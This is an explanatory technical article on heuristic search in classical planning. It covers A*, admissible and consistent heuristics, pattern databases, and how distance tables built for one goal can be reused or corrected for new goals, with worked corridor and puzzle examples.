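# Goal-specific heuristics in classical planning and learned heuristics that generalize across goals

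## Planning tasks, search algorithms and heuristics

Classical planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal, in a world where every action has one predictable result. Route finding, sliding-tile puzzles, the Rubik's Cube and the loading of delivery trucks are examples. Most planners solve such problems by heuristic search. They explore possible situations one after another, using a heuristic, which is an estimate of the remaining cost, to choose which one to explore next. The search procedure works for any goal, but the heuristic often works for only one, so someone has to rebuild or replace it when the goal changes.

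### Domains, instances and goals

Planners usually read problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits each problem into a domain and an instance. The domain defines predicates, which name the properties and relations that can hold, and action schemas, which are templates for actions. The instance supplies the objects, the initial state and the goal. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) illustrates the split with Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot hand moves blocks between a table and towers. The domain's four predicates are on(x, y), ontable(x), clear(x) (nothing lies on x) and holding(x). Filling a predicate's slots with objects gives a ground atom, also called a fact, such as on(b3, b2). A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment.

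Their three-block instance starts from a single tower, with b3 on top, b2 in the middle and b1 on the table:

s0 = {on(b3, b2), on(b2, b1), clear(b3), ontable(b1)}

An action schema lists preconditions and effects. The action unstack(x, y) requires that block x is on y, x is clear and the hand is free. Afterwards, the hand holds x, and y is clear. In s0 the only possible action is unstack(b3, b2). The goal is the single fact on(b1, b2), and reaching it takes six actions: unstack b3, put it down, unstack b2, put it down, pick up b1, and stack it on b2.

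This goal does not mention b3. Three blocks and a hand can form 22 different states, and four of them satisfy on(b1, b2), with b3 alone on the table, on b1, under b2, or in the robot's hand. A planning goal is a partial description, and usually many states fit it. In the delivery domain of *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), a goal may require one package to be at the office and one truck to have a certain free capacity, with the other packages and trucks arranged in any way. People can also state a goal without knowing any state that meets it. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) gives the example of chemical synthesis, where the states are molecules and the goal is a property that the final molecule should have. A program can check whether a given molecule has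 the property even if no one yet knows of a molecule that does.

Even Blocksworld is too large to work through by hand, so the example here is a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. An agent stands in one cell and can step to a neighbouring cell at a cost of 1. The state is the number of the agent's cell, and the goal is a cell or a set of cells, such as cell 10 or either end of the corridor. A simple algorithm is enough for eleven states. The Rubik's Cube has about 4.33 × 10^19 states, too many for a program to write out the whole graph, so the program has to generate states as it searches, ideally only a few of them.

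### A* and its relatives

The standard algorithm for this is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced. A* keeps two numbers for each state n that it has generated. The first, g(n), is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n. The second, h(n), is the heuristic's estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their sum,

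f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

estimates the cost of a whole solution that passes through n. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Put the start state on a list of open states.
2. Select the open state with the smallest f.
3. If that state satisfies the goal, stop, and recover the path by following the pointers back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the state and expand it, which means generating all its successors. Give each new successor its f and a pointer back, and put it on the open list. If the search has found a cheaper path to a state it already had, update that state's g and pointer, and reopen the state if it was closed. Go back to step 2.

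If the agent starts in cell 4 of the corridor, the goal is cell 10, and h(s) = 10 − s, then cell 4 has f = 0 + 6 = 6. Expanding it puts cell 3 on the open list with f = 1 + 7 = 8 and cell 5 with f = 1 + 5 = 6. A* therefore expands cell 5 next, then cells 6, 7, 8 and 9, all with f = 6, before it selects cell 10 and stops. It has expanded six cells, none of them to the left of the start. With h = 0 everywhere, A* orders cells by g alone, so it searches evenly in both directions and expands all ten other cells before it selects cell 10.

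Weighted A* ranks states by f = g + w·h with w greater than 1, so that the estimate counts for more than the cost already paid. The search tends to head for the goal more directly and may return a more expensive path. The loss has a limit: if h never overestimates, the path costs at most w times the optimum, which follows from a more general theorem of Dechter and Pearl (1985), in *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A*. (In Agostinelli's software the user shrinks g instead of enlarging h. For any positive factor on g, the resulting order of states is the same as for some w.)

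Greedy best-first search ignores g and always expands the open state with the smallest h. *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (Bettker, Minini et al., 2022) traces the algorithm to Doran and Michie (1966). In a finite state space, it finds a plan whenever one exists, but there is no bound on the plan's cost. The paper also notes that a more accurate heuristic generally, but not always, makes best-first search algorithms more effective.

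A greedy policy repeatedly moves to the successor of the current state with the best heuristic value. Unlike greedy best-first search, it does not search and keeps no list of alternatives to return to. This is all a planner needs when the heuristic is perfect and actions have unit cost, but a single wrong value can make the policy fail. Suppose that in the corridor, with cell 10 as the goal, h gives cell 5 the value 9 instead of 5. From cell 4, the policy compares 7 (cell 3) with 9 (cell 5) and steps left. From cell 3, it compares 8 (cell 2) with 6 (cell 4) and steps right, so it alternates between the two cells forever. Greedy best-first search with the same heuristic makes two or three unnecessary expansions on the left, then expands cell 5 from its open list and continues to the goal. Success as a greedy policy is therefore stronger evidence of a learned heuristic's quality than success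 inside a search, because the search can recover from the heuristic's mistakes.

### The perfect heuristic has two arguments

The best possible heuristic gives the true remaining cost. The usual symbol for it is h*, and its value depends both on the present state and on the goal. Let d(s, t) be the cost of the cheapest path from state s to state t. Then

h*(s, G) = the smallest d(s, t) over all states t that satisfy G,

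and h*(s, G) is infinite if no path leads from s to any such state. In the three-block instance, with every action costing 1, h*(s0, G) is 6 for the goal on(b1, b2), 2 for the goal ontable(b3), and 0 for the goal on(b3, b2), which already holds. The state is the same each time. In the corridor, an agent in cell 4 is 6 steps from the goal if the goal is cell 10, but only 4 if either end will do.

Most of the literature writes h(s) and leaves the goal out. The habit is as old as A*. Hart and colleagues begin with a cost between two nodes, h(n, t), take the minimum over the set of goal nodes, and from then on write h(n) "for simplicity". Helmert (2025), in *State-Space Search*, lecture notes from the University of Basel, defines a heuristic as a function from states to non-negative numbers or infinity, with the goal fixed in the background as part of the state space. Sometimes the missing argument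 turns up on the other side of the equals sign. The STRIPS planner of 1971 used the number of goal facts not yet true as its heuristic, which Speck (2022), in *Planning Heuristics*, writes as h(s) := |G \ s|. The goal G is plainly an input to this function, and only its name hides the fact. (It is also a poor estimate. For s0 and the goal on(b1, b2) it gives 1, where the true cost is 6.)

The shorthand h(s), which omits the goal, is harmless when a planner faces one task at a time, but it becomes misleading when someone stores or learns h for reuse, because the notation doesn't show whether the function works for a new goal. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) are unusually explicit about this in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**. They assume for most of their analysis that all instances share one goal state, and when they drop this assumption, they note that a different goal requires a different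 heuristic. Agostinelli includes the goal in the notation from the start, writing h(s, g).

### Admissible and consistent heuristics

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the true remaining cost, that is, if h(s) ≤ h*(s, G) for every state s. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a cheapest path. Suppose that A* were about to stop at a goal state by a path that costs more than C, the optimal cost. Some state n on an optimal path is then still open, with its cheapest path from the start already found. Since h(n) does not overestimate, f(n) is at most C. This is less than the f-value of the goal state, so A* would have selected n first. In their example, the states are cities and h is the straight-line distance to the goal city, which is never longer than the distance by road.

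A heuristic h is consistent if h(s) ≤ c + h(s') whenever an action of cost c leads from state s to state s', so its value never falls by more than the cost of the step. Torralba and Croitoru, in *Heuristic Search*, illustrate this with driving. After a 100 km drive, the straight-line distance to the destination cannot have shrunk by more than 100 km. Their counterexample is a heuristic for the trip to Moscow that gives 1000 for Saarbrücken and 100 for Kaiserslautern. Both values are valid lower bounds on the true distance, but the heuristic is inconsistent because the two cities are far less than 900 km apart.

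With a consistent heuristic, A* has already found the cheapest path to a state by the time it closes that state, so it never has to reopen one. With an admissible but inconsistent heuristic, A* still returns a cheapest path but may expand the same state repeatedly. Dechter and Pearl compared A* with other algorithms that return cheapest paths whenever the heuristic is admissible. They showed that if the heuristic is also consistent, A* is optimal in this class, meaning that, apart from tie-breaking, it expands no state that another algorithm in the class with the same information could skip. Without consistency, no algorithm in the class is optimal in this sense, including A*.

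Admissibility depends on the goal because it compares h with h*(s, G), so a heuristic can be admissible for one goal and not for the next. In the corridor, h(s) = 10 − s is exact when the goal is cell 10, but it is too high if the goal moves to cell 9, because h(9) = 1 and the true cost from there is 0. The consistency inequality does not contain the goal, so 10 − s satisfies it for every goal. The goal matters only for the extra requirement that h be 0 at every goal state. A consistent heuristic that meets this requirement is also admissible, which follows from adding up the inequalities along a cheapest path.

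Dechter and Pearl observed that admissibility can force A* to spend a disproportionate amount of time discriminating among roughly equal candidates, and many planners give it up for speed. Heuristics learned from data are usually inadmissible, as Futuhi and Sturtevant note, so a search that uses them is not guaranteed to find an optimal path.

### Where the goal sits

In the four steps of A*, the goal appears only inside h and in step 3, as a test that a state passes or fails. The same is true of the general scheme for forward search in Kvarnström's *Heuristics for Forward State Space Search*, where one line checks whether the current state satisfies the goal and another leaves open which state to select next. The algorithm will still run with a different goal test.

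Keeping the old heuristic when the goal changes can make the search inefficient. If the agent still starts in cell 4 and h(s) = 10 − s, but the goal test changes from cell 10 to cell 0, A* first expands every cell from 4 to the end of the corridor at 10, because they all have f = 6. It then expands cells 3, 2 and 1 before reaching the goal, for a total of ten expansions when four would have been enough. The path it returns is still the shortest, since h is consistent and there is only one goal cell, but in a state space as large as that of the Rubik's Cube, the search might never finish. Hart and colleagues described A* as a family of algorithms in which the choice of h selects one member, and in these terms the planner is using the wrong member for the new goal.

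A* itself needs only a goal test. A planner's other information about the goal may be in stored values. In the corridor, these are the eleven numbers 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0, which are correct only when the goal is cell 10. For larger problems, they are pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances in a simplified copy of the state space. The planner may instead compute the heuristic for each task. In the corridor, it reads the number of the goal cell from the task and does a subtraction. In general, it can solve an easier task, such as the delete relaxation, in which actions never make a fact false. The goal may also be an input to a learned function, as in the neural network of Aichmüller and colleagues, which receives the facts of the current state and the facts of the goal.

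## Pattern databases, the distance tables built for one goal

A table with one number for every state, like the corridor's, would be far too large for the Rubik's Cube. A pattern database groups states together and treats each group as one state, so that the table fits in memory. The program stores each group's exact distance to the goal and uses it as an estimate for the full problem.

### Building a table for the 8-puzzle

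The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty cell, the blank, in a 3 × 3 frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank. Suppose that the goal is this arrangement:

    _ 1 2
    3 4 5
    6 7 8

The pieces have 9! = 362,880 arrangements, but a parity rule splits these into two halves with no moves between them, so only 181,440 can reach the goal. A program builds and uses a pattern database for the puzzle as follows.

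1. Choose a pattern, which is the set of pieces to keep track of. Here it consists of tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the blank.
2. Map each state to an abstract state by erasing the numbers on the other four tiles. The five remaining pieces can occupy 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120 combinations of cells, so there are 15,120 abstract states.
3. Map the goal in the same way and store the value 0 for the resulting abstract goal.
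4. Search backward from the abstract goal, breadth first, and store for each new abstract state the number of moves it took to reach it. Two abstract states get the value 1, four get the value 2, and the search continues until all 15,120 have a value.
5. When solving a puzzle, erase the same four numbers in the current state, find the entry for the result, and use the stored value as h(s).

The state that differs from the goal only in its top row, which reads 1, 2, blank, has an entry of 2, its true distance. If the blank and tiles 1 to 4 are in their goal positions but tiles 5, 6 and 7 have traded places in a cycle, the entry is 0, although the puzzle is unsolved. Each abstract state stands for twelve reachable states, and the table gives them all the same entry.

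The values are nevertheless admissible. Erasing numbers takes no moves away, so any sequence of slides that solves the puzzle also leads from the abstract state to the abstract goal, and the shortest abstract solution cannot be longer. They are consistent for a similar reason. If one move leads from s to s', the same move leads between their abstract states, so the entry for s is at most 1 more than the entry for s'. Holte (2014), in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, gives the general condition. An abstraction is a mapping φ that never increases a distance, so that d(φ(s), φ(t)) ≤ d(s, t) for all states s and t, and the heuristic is

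h(s) = d(φ(s), φ(goal)).

### The 15-puzzle and the Rubik's Cube

Culberson and Schaeffer introduced pattern databases in 1996 and tested them on the 15-puzzle, the 4 × 4 sliding-tile puzzle, which has about 10^13 states. Their fuller account, *Pattern Databases* (1998), describes two patterns, each with seven tiles and the blank. The "fringe" pattern has the tiles of the right column and bottom row, and the "corner" pattern has a block of tiles at the bottom left and the rest of the bottom row. Each table has 518,918,400 entries of one byte, and a parallel computer with 128 processors built each in less than an hour.

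Their search algorithm was iterative-deepening A* (IDA*), which needs far less memory than A*. It searches depth first, abandons a path when f exceeds a limit, and starts again with a higher limit if it finds no solution. The comparison heuristic was Manhattan distance, which sums the horizontal and vertical steps from each tile to its goal cell. On a standard set of 100 positions, IDA* with Manhattan distance searched 36.3 billion nodes in total. Adding the fringe table reduced this 346-fold, and adding the corner table instead reduced it 437-fold. Both tables together were too large for the machine's memory, so the program loaded half of each, chosen by the position of the blank, and reached a 1,038-fold reduction. The gain in running time was much smaller, about 6-fold, or 12-fold with fewer lookups per state, because Manhattan distance takes so little time to compute.

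A year after the first paper, the method produced the first optimal solutions to random instances of the Rubik's Cube. The Cube has eight movable corner pieces and twelve movable edge pieces. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, built one table for the corners, with 88,179,840 entries, and one for each half of the edges, with 42,577,920 entries each. The three tables took up 82 megabytes and took about an hour to compute. For each state, the program looked up all three values and used the largest.

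Korf scrambled the Cube ten times, with 100 random moves each time, and solved every instance optimally, one in 16 moves, three in 17 and six in 18. The easiest took 3.7 billion nodes and the hardest just over a trillion. At 700,000 nodes per second, the hardest search must have run for about 17 days. Korf estimated that solving instances at depth 18 with a version of Manhattan distance instead of the tables would take over 250 years. The tables raised the heuristic's average value only from 5.5 to about 8.9 moves, but each additional move lets IDA* cut off its paths one level earlier, in a tree that grows by a factor of about 13 per level.

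### Tables whose values can be added

Korf took the largest of his three values because adding them could overestimate. One twist of the Cube moves four corners and four edges, so the same twist may count in all three tables. Adding values from the 15-puzzle tables could also overestimate, since they include the moves of the erased tiles.

*Additive Pattern Database Heuristics* (Felner, Korf and Hanan, 2011; first appeared in 2004) describes and extends a remedy for sliding-tile puzzles. The program divides the tiles into groups that do not overlap and builds a table for each group, counting only the moves of tiles in that group. Since each move slides one tile, it counts in at most one table, so the sum of the values is still admissible.

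On 1,000 random instances of the 15-puzzle, whose optimal solutions averaged 52.6 moves, the average Manhattan distance from the starting positions was 36.9. Using one table for a group of seven tiles and another for a group of eight raised the average estimate to 45.6. This cut the average search from 401 million nodes to 36,710, and from 53 seconds to 28 milliseconds, but the tables took up 576 megabytes of memory. With four groups of six tiles, the method also solved instances of the 24-puzzle (5 × 5). Ordinary pattern databases are of little use there, because a table for six tiles and the blank would have over 2.4 billion entries, almost all with values below the Manhattan distance.

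Felner, Korf and Hanan point out that Manhattan distance is a set of additive pattern databases with one tile in each group. Efficient programs store it as a small table of each tile's distance from every cell to its goal cell. A program can also compute the same distance from the coordinates of the tile and its goal cell, so it doesn't need new table entries when the goal changes. For larger groups of tiles, no comparable formula is available, so the program has to use a table.

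### Pattern databases in planning

For the puzzles, people chose the patterns and wrote the lookup code by hand. In *Planning with Pattern Databases*, Edelkamp (2001) automated the process for planning tasks. His program first sorts the facts into groups so that exactly one fact in each group is true in any reachable state. In Blocksworld with blocks a, b, c and d, one group describes what is on top of a: on(b, a), on(c, a), on(d, a), clear(a) or holding(a). A pattern is a selection of these groups. The program deletes all other facts from the states, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of the actions, and searches backward as before.

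In Edelkamp's example, the goal is the tower d on c on a on b. A table for the group above has 0 for on(c, a), 1 for clear(a) and 2 for each of the other three facts. A second table tracks what is on b and what is on c. In the starting state, b is on c, c on a, a on d, and d on the table. The first table gives 0, since c is already on a, and the second gives 4. The true distance is 10, because c has to come off a and go back later, which neither table records. Larger patterns would capture more of these interactions but take more memory.

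Edelkamp also specified that the values can be added if no action changes facts in more than one of the selections. Logistics, a domain of trucks, airplanes and packages, meets this condition for any selection. His planner solved every Logistics problem from the 2000 planning competition, the largest of which has about 10^85 states, though its plans were not necessarily optimal because it used weighted A* with w = 2. In Blocksworld, it found optimal plans and performed about as well as the best optimal planners of the time, until they all ran out of memory on problems with 13 blocks.

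Edelkamp's running times include the time spent building the tables, because the planner must build new ones for each competition problem, which has its own objects and goal. His procedure is a heuristic generator that accepts any goal, but each table it produces is a goal-specific heuristic.

### What a new goal changes

Felner, Barer and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations*, put the limitation plainly: "PDBs are goal-specific; they only provide heuristics for a single goal state." (For a partial goal, Edelkamp's backward search starts from all abstract states that satisfy it, and the resulting table is then right for that set.)

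In Holte's formula h(s) = d(φ(s), φ(goal)), the mapping φ does not depend on the goal. In the 8-puzzle, a program can erase the numbers on tiles 5 to 8 whatever the goal is, and the 15,120 abstract states, the moves between them and the scheme for finding an entry all stay the same. The stored distances depend on the goal, because the backward search started from one abstract goal. If a new goal puts tile 1 in the bottom right corner, the old table gives a positive value to every state that satisfies the new goal, so the heuristic is no longer admissible.

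The choice of pattern depends partly on the goal. Edelkamp packs groups of facts into tables by size, regardless of the goal. His basic scheme also drops every group that the goal does not mention, though his actual program keeps them. Culberson and Schaeffer's choice of tiles depends on the goal less obviously. They found that the best patterns are those that the rest of the solution hardly disturbs. Once the fringe tiles are home, the remaining tiles form an 8-puzzle that a player can solve while barely moving the fringe tiles. If a new goal scattered the same seven tiles over the board, the program could still build a valid table for them, but the table would probably be worse.

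### Reusing a table through symmetry

Some problems have enough symmetry for an old table to work with a new goal. Suppose that the 8-puzzle's new goal is

    _ 8 7
    6 5 4
    3 2 1

with the blank in the same corner as before. Rename tile 8 as 1, tile 7 as 2, and so on. The new goal becomes the old one, and if the program renames the tiles of the current state in the same way, the distance between them is unchanged, because the rules of the puzzle do not mention the numbers on the tiles. The old table then gives a valid estimate, although it now tracks tiles 8, 7, 6 and 5. By this method, one table covers all 40,320 full arrangements that have the blank in that corner.

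The blank is the exception, because its position determines which moves are possible. Culberson and Schaeffer encountered this when they reflected the board to get additional estimates for their one goal. A reflection across the diagonal through the blank's goal cell leaves that cell in place, so the estimate needs no correction. A left-right reflection puts the blank in the wrong corner, three moves from home on a 4 × 4 board, so they subtracted 3 from the value. If a new goal's blank is k moves from the old position, the program can likewise slide it there, rename the tiles, look up the value and subtract k, which gives an admissible but weaker estimate.

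Duality is a related symmetry, and Felner, Barer and colleagues say it can make one table work for many goals. Felner, Zahavi and colleagues (2005) introduced it in *Dual Lookups in Pattern Databases* to get a second estimate for the same goal. Suppose that a table for the 15-puzzle tracks tiles 2, 3, 6 and 7. An ordinary lookup gives a lower bound on the moves needed to bring these four tiles home. The dual lookup considers the tiles that now occupy those four home cells, for example 9, 5, 15 and 12. After renaming, the same table gives a lower bound for bringing those tiles home. On TopSpin, a puzzle in which the player reverses short runs of tokens on a ring, replacing one ordinary lookup with one dual lookup reduced the average search from 40.0 million nodes to 7.6 million with no extra memory. Dual values are admissible but can be inconsistent.

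The method requires each object to be in exactly one location and each location to hold exactly one object. TopSpin and the Rubik's Cube meet this requirement, but the Towers of Hanoi does not, because one peg can hold several disks. *Dual Search in Permutation State Spaces* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2006) gives the precise conditions. Every state must be a permutation of the same set of constants, actions must rearrange the contents of locations without referring to particular constants, and every action must have an inverse of equal cost. In the simplest version, every action must also be possible in every state, which is true of the Cube but not of a puzzle with a blank. Under these conditions, each state has a dual state that is the same distance from the goal.

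These conditions also allow the table to be reused for a new goal. If a sequence of actions leads from s to the new goal, the same sequence leads from a renamed version of s to the old goal, so the two distances are equal and the old table applies. This works for every reachable full goal on the Cube, because the Cube has no blank. It generally fails in a delivery domain, because a truck cannot trade names with a package, and two trucks can trade names only if they have the same capacity and can use the same roads.

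Holte describes a symmetry that extends a table to larger problems rather than new goals. In the Towers of Hanoi, a table built for one set of k disks is valid for every other set of k disks. A program solving a puzzle with 2k disks can therefore look up both halves in the same table and add the values, with more lookups for more disks. When the same idea was applied to the pancake puzzle, where the player sorts a stack by flipping its upper part, the number of search nodes grew only 120-fold as the stack grew from 20 to 40 pancakes.

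All the renaming methods require the new goal to be a full state, like the goal the table was built for. Suppose the goal is only that tiles 1, 2 and 3 occupy their usual cells, with the other pieces anywhere. Renaming turns one arrangement into one arrangement, so it cannot turn the 720 arrangements that satisfy this goal into the single old goal. The old table is also inadmissible here, because when tiles 1, 2 and 3 are in place but tile 4 is not, the true remaining cost is 0 and the table gives a positive number. A program could treat each arrangement as a separate full goal and take the smallest estimate, but that would require hundreds of lookups per state. Rebuilding the table is more practical. The pattern can stay the same, but the backward search now starts with the value 0 at 30 abstract states, one for each way to place tile 4 and the blank in the six free cells. The new table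 can be reused, but only for goals of the same form, such as tiles 6, 7 and 8 in those three cells.

### Computing only the distances a search needs

When a planner needs new distances, it can also compute only some of them. An instance-dependent pattern database is a partial table built for one start and one goal. The search that builds it runs backward from the abstract goal toward the abstract start and skips regions that the real search is unlikely to visit. The method requires no symmetry and works for partial goals, but the table may lack entries needed for a different start, even when the goal is the same.

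Hierarchical heuristic search does not build a table in advance. Whenever the main search needs h(s), it starts a smaller search in the abstract space, from φ(s) to the abstract goal, and saves the result for reuse. Holte reports that solving one instance requires only about 1% of the entries of the full table. Memory use falls by a factor closer to ten, since a table with gaps takes more space per entry than a complete one. According to Felner, Barer and colleagues, the first algorithm of this kind, Hierarchical A*, did not improve much on plain breadth-first search. Hierarchical search has an advantage when goals change because the abstract search takes the goal as an argument, so there is no full table to discard.

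### When a table pays for itself

Korf notes that the program has to build its tables only once for each goal state and can spread the time this takes over all instances with that goal. How much this matters depends on how hard the instances are. His Rubik's Cube searches averaged 353 billion nodes and took almost six days each, while building the tables took one hour. If every instance had had a different goal and there had been no symmetry to exploit, rebuilding the tables each time would still have added less than 1% to the running time.

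For the 15-puzzle, the additive tables of Felner, Korf and Hanan save about 53 seconds per instance compared with Manhattan distance. If building them took an hour on the same machine, 68 instances with the same goal would make up for that hour. If the goal changed each time, the program would spend an hour building tables to save less than a minute, so computing Manhattan distance from the coordinates would be faster.

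Korf conjectured that the number of nodes t in a search is about n/m, where n is the number of states in the problem and m the number of entries in memory. On the Cube, this predicts 250 billion nodes, within a factor of 1.4 of his average. If adding an entry to the table takes about as long as generating a node, a single instance takes m + n/m steps in total, which is smallest when m = √n and comes to 2√n. Holte also concludes that the total grows with the square root of n. If k instances share a goal, the total is m + kn/m, the best table has √(kn) entries, and the number of steps per instance falls to 2√(n/k). With a hundred starts, each instance therefore takes a tenth as long if they all share one goal as it would if each had its own. The estimate is crude, since the conjecture assumes that the number of abstract states grows exponentially with distance from the goal.

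That assumption fails on road maps and game maps, where the goal also changes with almost every query. A state is only a pair of coordinates, and erasing one leaves too little information to be useful. Felner, Barer and colleagues instead tried merging neighbouring points on a game map. This reduced the number of points from 11,614 to 3,455, but it also cut the longest distance from about 157 moves to 80, so the estimates could miss about half of the true distance. In the 15-puzzle, by contrast, the hardest position is 80 moves from the goal, and a table about a million times smaller than the state space still contains values as high as 55.

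## Using one goal's distances for another goal

Programs that search road maps and game maps use a different kind of table, which holds exact distances in the map itself and works for any destination. The table relies on the effect of changing a program's goal test while keeping its old heuristic.

When the goal moves from cell 10 to cell 0 and the table stays the same, A* searches the whole right side of the corridor before it turns left. Starting from the middle, cell 5, it selects all eleven cells, counting the goal, whereas it would select six with the right heuristic. With h = 0 everywhere, it would select ten or eleven, depending on how it breaks the tie between the two ends, so the old table is no better than having no heuristic. Greedy best-first search selects the same cells in the same order as A* with the old table. It also reaches the goal, because cell 4 is still on its open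 list when it reaches the end of the corridor at cell 10. The corridor figures and the other small examples below are hand calculations, not published experiments.

An outdated heuristic slows a search, but it leads a greedy policy, which keeps no such list, to the wrong place. The policy moves from cell 5 to cell 10, where the new goal test fails, and then alternates between cells 9 and 10 forever.

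### Why A* still finds a cheapest path

The corridor offers only one path to each cell, so A* could hardly have returned a bad one. With many paths to choose from, A* still returns a cheapest one if h is consistent and the new goal is a single state g'. Adding up the consistency inequalities along a cheapest path from any state s to g' gives

h(s) − h(g') ≤ d(s, g').

The left side is a heuristic for the new goal. It never overestimates, it is 0 at g', and it is consistent, because subtracting the same number everywhere leaves the differences between states unchanged. A* with this heuristic therefore returns an optimal path. The program can skip the subtraction, which would lower every f-value by the same amount, h(g'), and so would not change the order in which A* selects states. Even if the old table is inadmissible for the new goal, A* using it still returns an optimal path and never reopens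 a state. By the same argument, weighted A* keeps its bound of w times the optimum. Pattern databases are consistent, so one built for a different 8-puzzle goal still leads A* to a shortest solution when the new goal is a full arrangement of the tiles.

Goldberg and Harrelson (2005), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, describe the same fact in terms of edge lengths. They take any function π on the points of a map and change the length of each edge from v to w by subtracting π(v) and adding π(w). Along a path from x to y, the values at the points in between cancel, so every such path changes in length by π(y) − π(x), and the shortest path stays the shortest. Running A* with heuristic π is equivalent to running Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with h = 0, on the changed lengths. Dijkstra's algorithm only needs these lengths not to be negative, and consistency ensures this. The argument does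 not depend on which goal π was designed for.

How much time the old heuristic wastes depends on where the new goal lies. If the heuristic gives exact distances to the old goal, A* expands every state s for which the trip from the start through s to the old goal is shorter than the trip from the start through the new goal to the old one. On an open plain with straight-line distances, these states fill an ellipse with the start and the old goal as foci and the new goal on its edge. If the new goal is on the way to the old one, the ellipse shrinks to a line and the old heuristic is as good as a new one. If the two goals are equally far from the start, the ellipse has 1.3 times the area that a blind search would cover when they lie at a right angle, and 2.1 times when they lie in opposite directions. In both cases, the program would do better without the heuristic.

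The argument also assumes that the old values are finite. Suppose the agent can only move right and the table stores distances to cell 5. The agent cannot reach cell 5 from cells 6 to 10, so the entries for those cells are infinite. If the new goal is cell 10, a program that discards states with infinite values will wrongly report that no path exists.

### Correcting the values for a moving target

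Koenig, Likhachev and Sun (2007), in *Speeding up Moving-Target Search*, put the subtraction to use for video-game characters that chase a target through a maze. After each A* search, their program improves its heuristic. Every state s that the search expanded gets the value g(target) − g(s), which is the length of the path to the target minus the distance from the start to s. When the target moves to a new cell t', the program corrects the value of every state to

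h'(s) = max(H(s, t'), h(s) − h(t')),

where H is a rough estimate that works for any pair of cells, such as Manhattan distance. They proved that h' is consistent for the new target.

*Generalized Adaptive A\** (Sun, Koenig and Yeoh, 2008) gives an example in which the target is four cells away by Manhattan distance, but walls make the shortest path ten steps long. After the first search, the agent's cell has the value 10. The target then moves to a neighbouring cell whose value is 1, so the agent's cell gets the value 10 − 1 = 9. This is the true distance, whereas Manhattan distance gives only 5. The algorithm keeps a running total of these corrections and applies it to a cell's value only when a search needs it, which avoids rewriting the whole table after every move.

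Sun and colleagues note that each correction can make the heuristic less informative. Taking the maximum with H keeps it from becoming worse than the rough estimate. Koenig and colleagues found that their method was about ten times as fast in mazes as D* Lite, a leading algorithm of the time that repairs its previous search tree instead of its heuristic.

### Goals that several states satisfy

Many states usually satisfy a planning goal, and for such goals the guarantee fails. Suppose the agent again starts in cell 5 with the table for goal 10, but the new goal is "cell 2 or cell 10". A* gives cell 10 an f-value of 5 + 0 = 5 and would give cell 2 an f-value of 3 + 8 = 11. It therefore returns the five-step path to cell 10 instead of the optimal three-step path to cell 2.

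The subtraction argument fails because the two goal states would need different constants, 8 for cell 2 and 0 for cell 10. With a consistent h, A* returns the goal state t with the smallest d(start, t) + h(t), so it favours goal states close to the old goal. Its solution exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between the largest and smallest h(t) among the new goal states. Here that difference is 8, and the solution exceeds the optimum by 2. If h(t) is the same for all the new goal states, the solution is optimal.

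A program can restore the guarantee by subtracting the largest old value among the new goal states and replacing negative results with 0. In the example this gives max(0, 2 − s), which is 0 for every cell from 2 to 10. The search is then nearly blind, but it finds cell 2 in three steps. Without the replacement, the subtraction would leave the order unchanged and A* would again go to cell 10. The program must also know the largest old value in the goal set, which is easy to find in a corridor but hard to find for a goal such as on(b1, b2) in an instance with many blocks, where the program may have no list of the states that satisfy the goal.

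### Heuristics that are not consistent

Even with a single new goal state, A* can return a suboptimal route if h is inconsistent. Suppose that a junction is connected to a new destination by a direct 3 km road and by a 2 km route with a village halfway along it. The heuristic, which estimates the distance to an old destination 20 km away, gives 10 for the village and 5 for both the junction and the new destination. All three values underestimate the distance to the old destination, so the heuristic is admissible for it. When A* searches for the new destination, it compares 1 + 10 = 11 for the village with 3 + 5 = 8 for the destination by the direct road, and it returns the 3 km route instead of the 2 km one. Subtracting h(g') = 5 makes the error visible, because the village's estimate is then 5 km when the new destination is 1 km away.

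Learned heuristics can easily contain such errors, because a network estimates each state separately and training does not force the estimates for neighbouring states to be consistent. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (2026) lowers all of a network's estimates by a fixed safety margin to keep them below the true cost. The paper notes that this leaves the differences between neighbouring states' estimates unchanged, so it cannot repair an inconsistency. In the paper's tests on puzzles, A* never had to reopen a state, which the paper takes as a sign that the network's estimates are consistent in practice. This is limited evidence, at least when the goal changes, because in the village example A* returns the wrong route without reopening any state.

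A network that exactly reproduces a consistent table is also consistent. Futuhi and Sturtevant report one such case, a network that learned the pattern database for eight corner pieces without error. If a network only approximates its targets, A* is not guaranteed to find an optimal path to a new goal.

### From one table to a heuristic for every goal

In the corridor, subtracting h(0) = 10 from the table for goal 10 gives −s as the estimate for goal 0, which is a valid but useless lower bound on the true distance, s. If the agent can reverse every step at the same cost, the distance from s to g equals the distance from g to s, so h(g) − h(s) is also a lower bound. The larger of the two bounds is |h(s) − h(g)|. For goal 0 this equals s, the exact distance, so a greedy policy that uses it goes straight to goal 0 instead of to the wrong end of the corridor.

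Nothing in this argument requires the table's original goal to be anyone's goal. The program can pick any state p, called a pivot here, and store the distance from every state to p. With several pivots it takes the best bound:

h(s, g) = max over pivots p of |d(s, p) − d(g, p)|.

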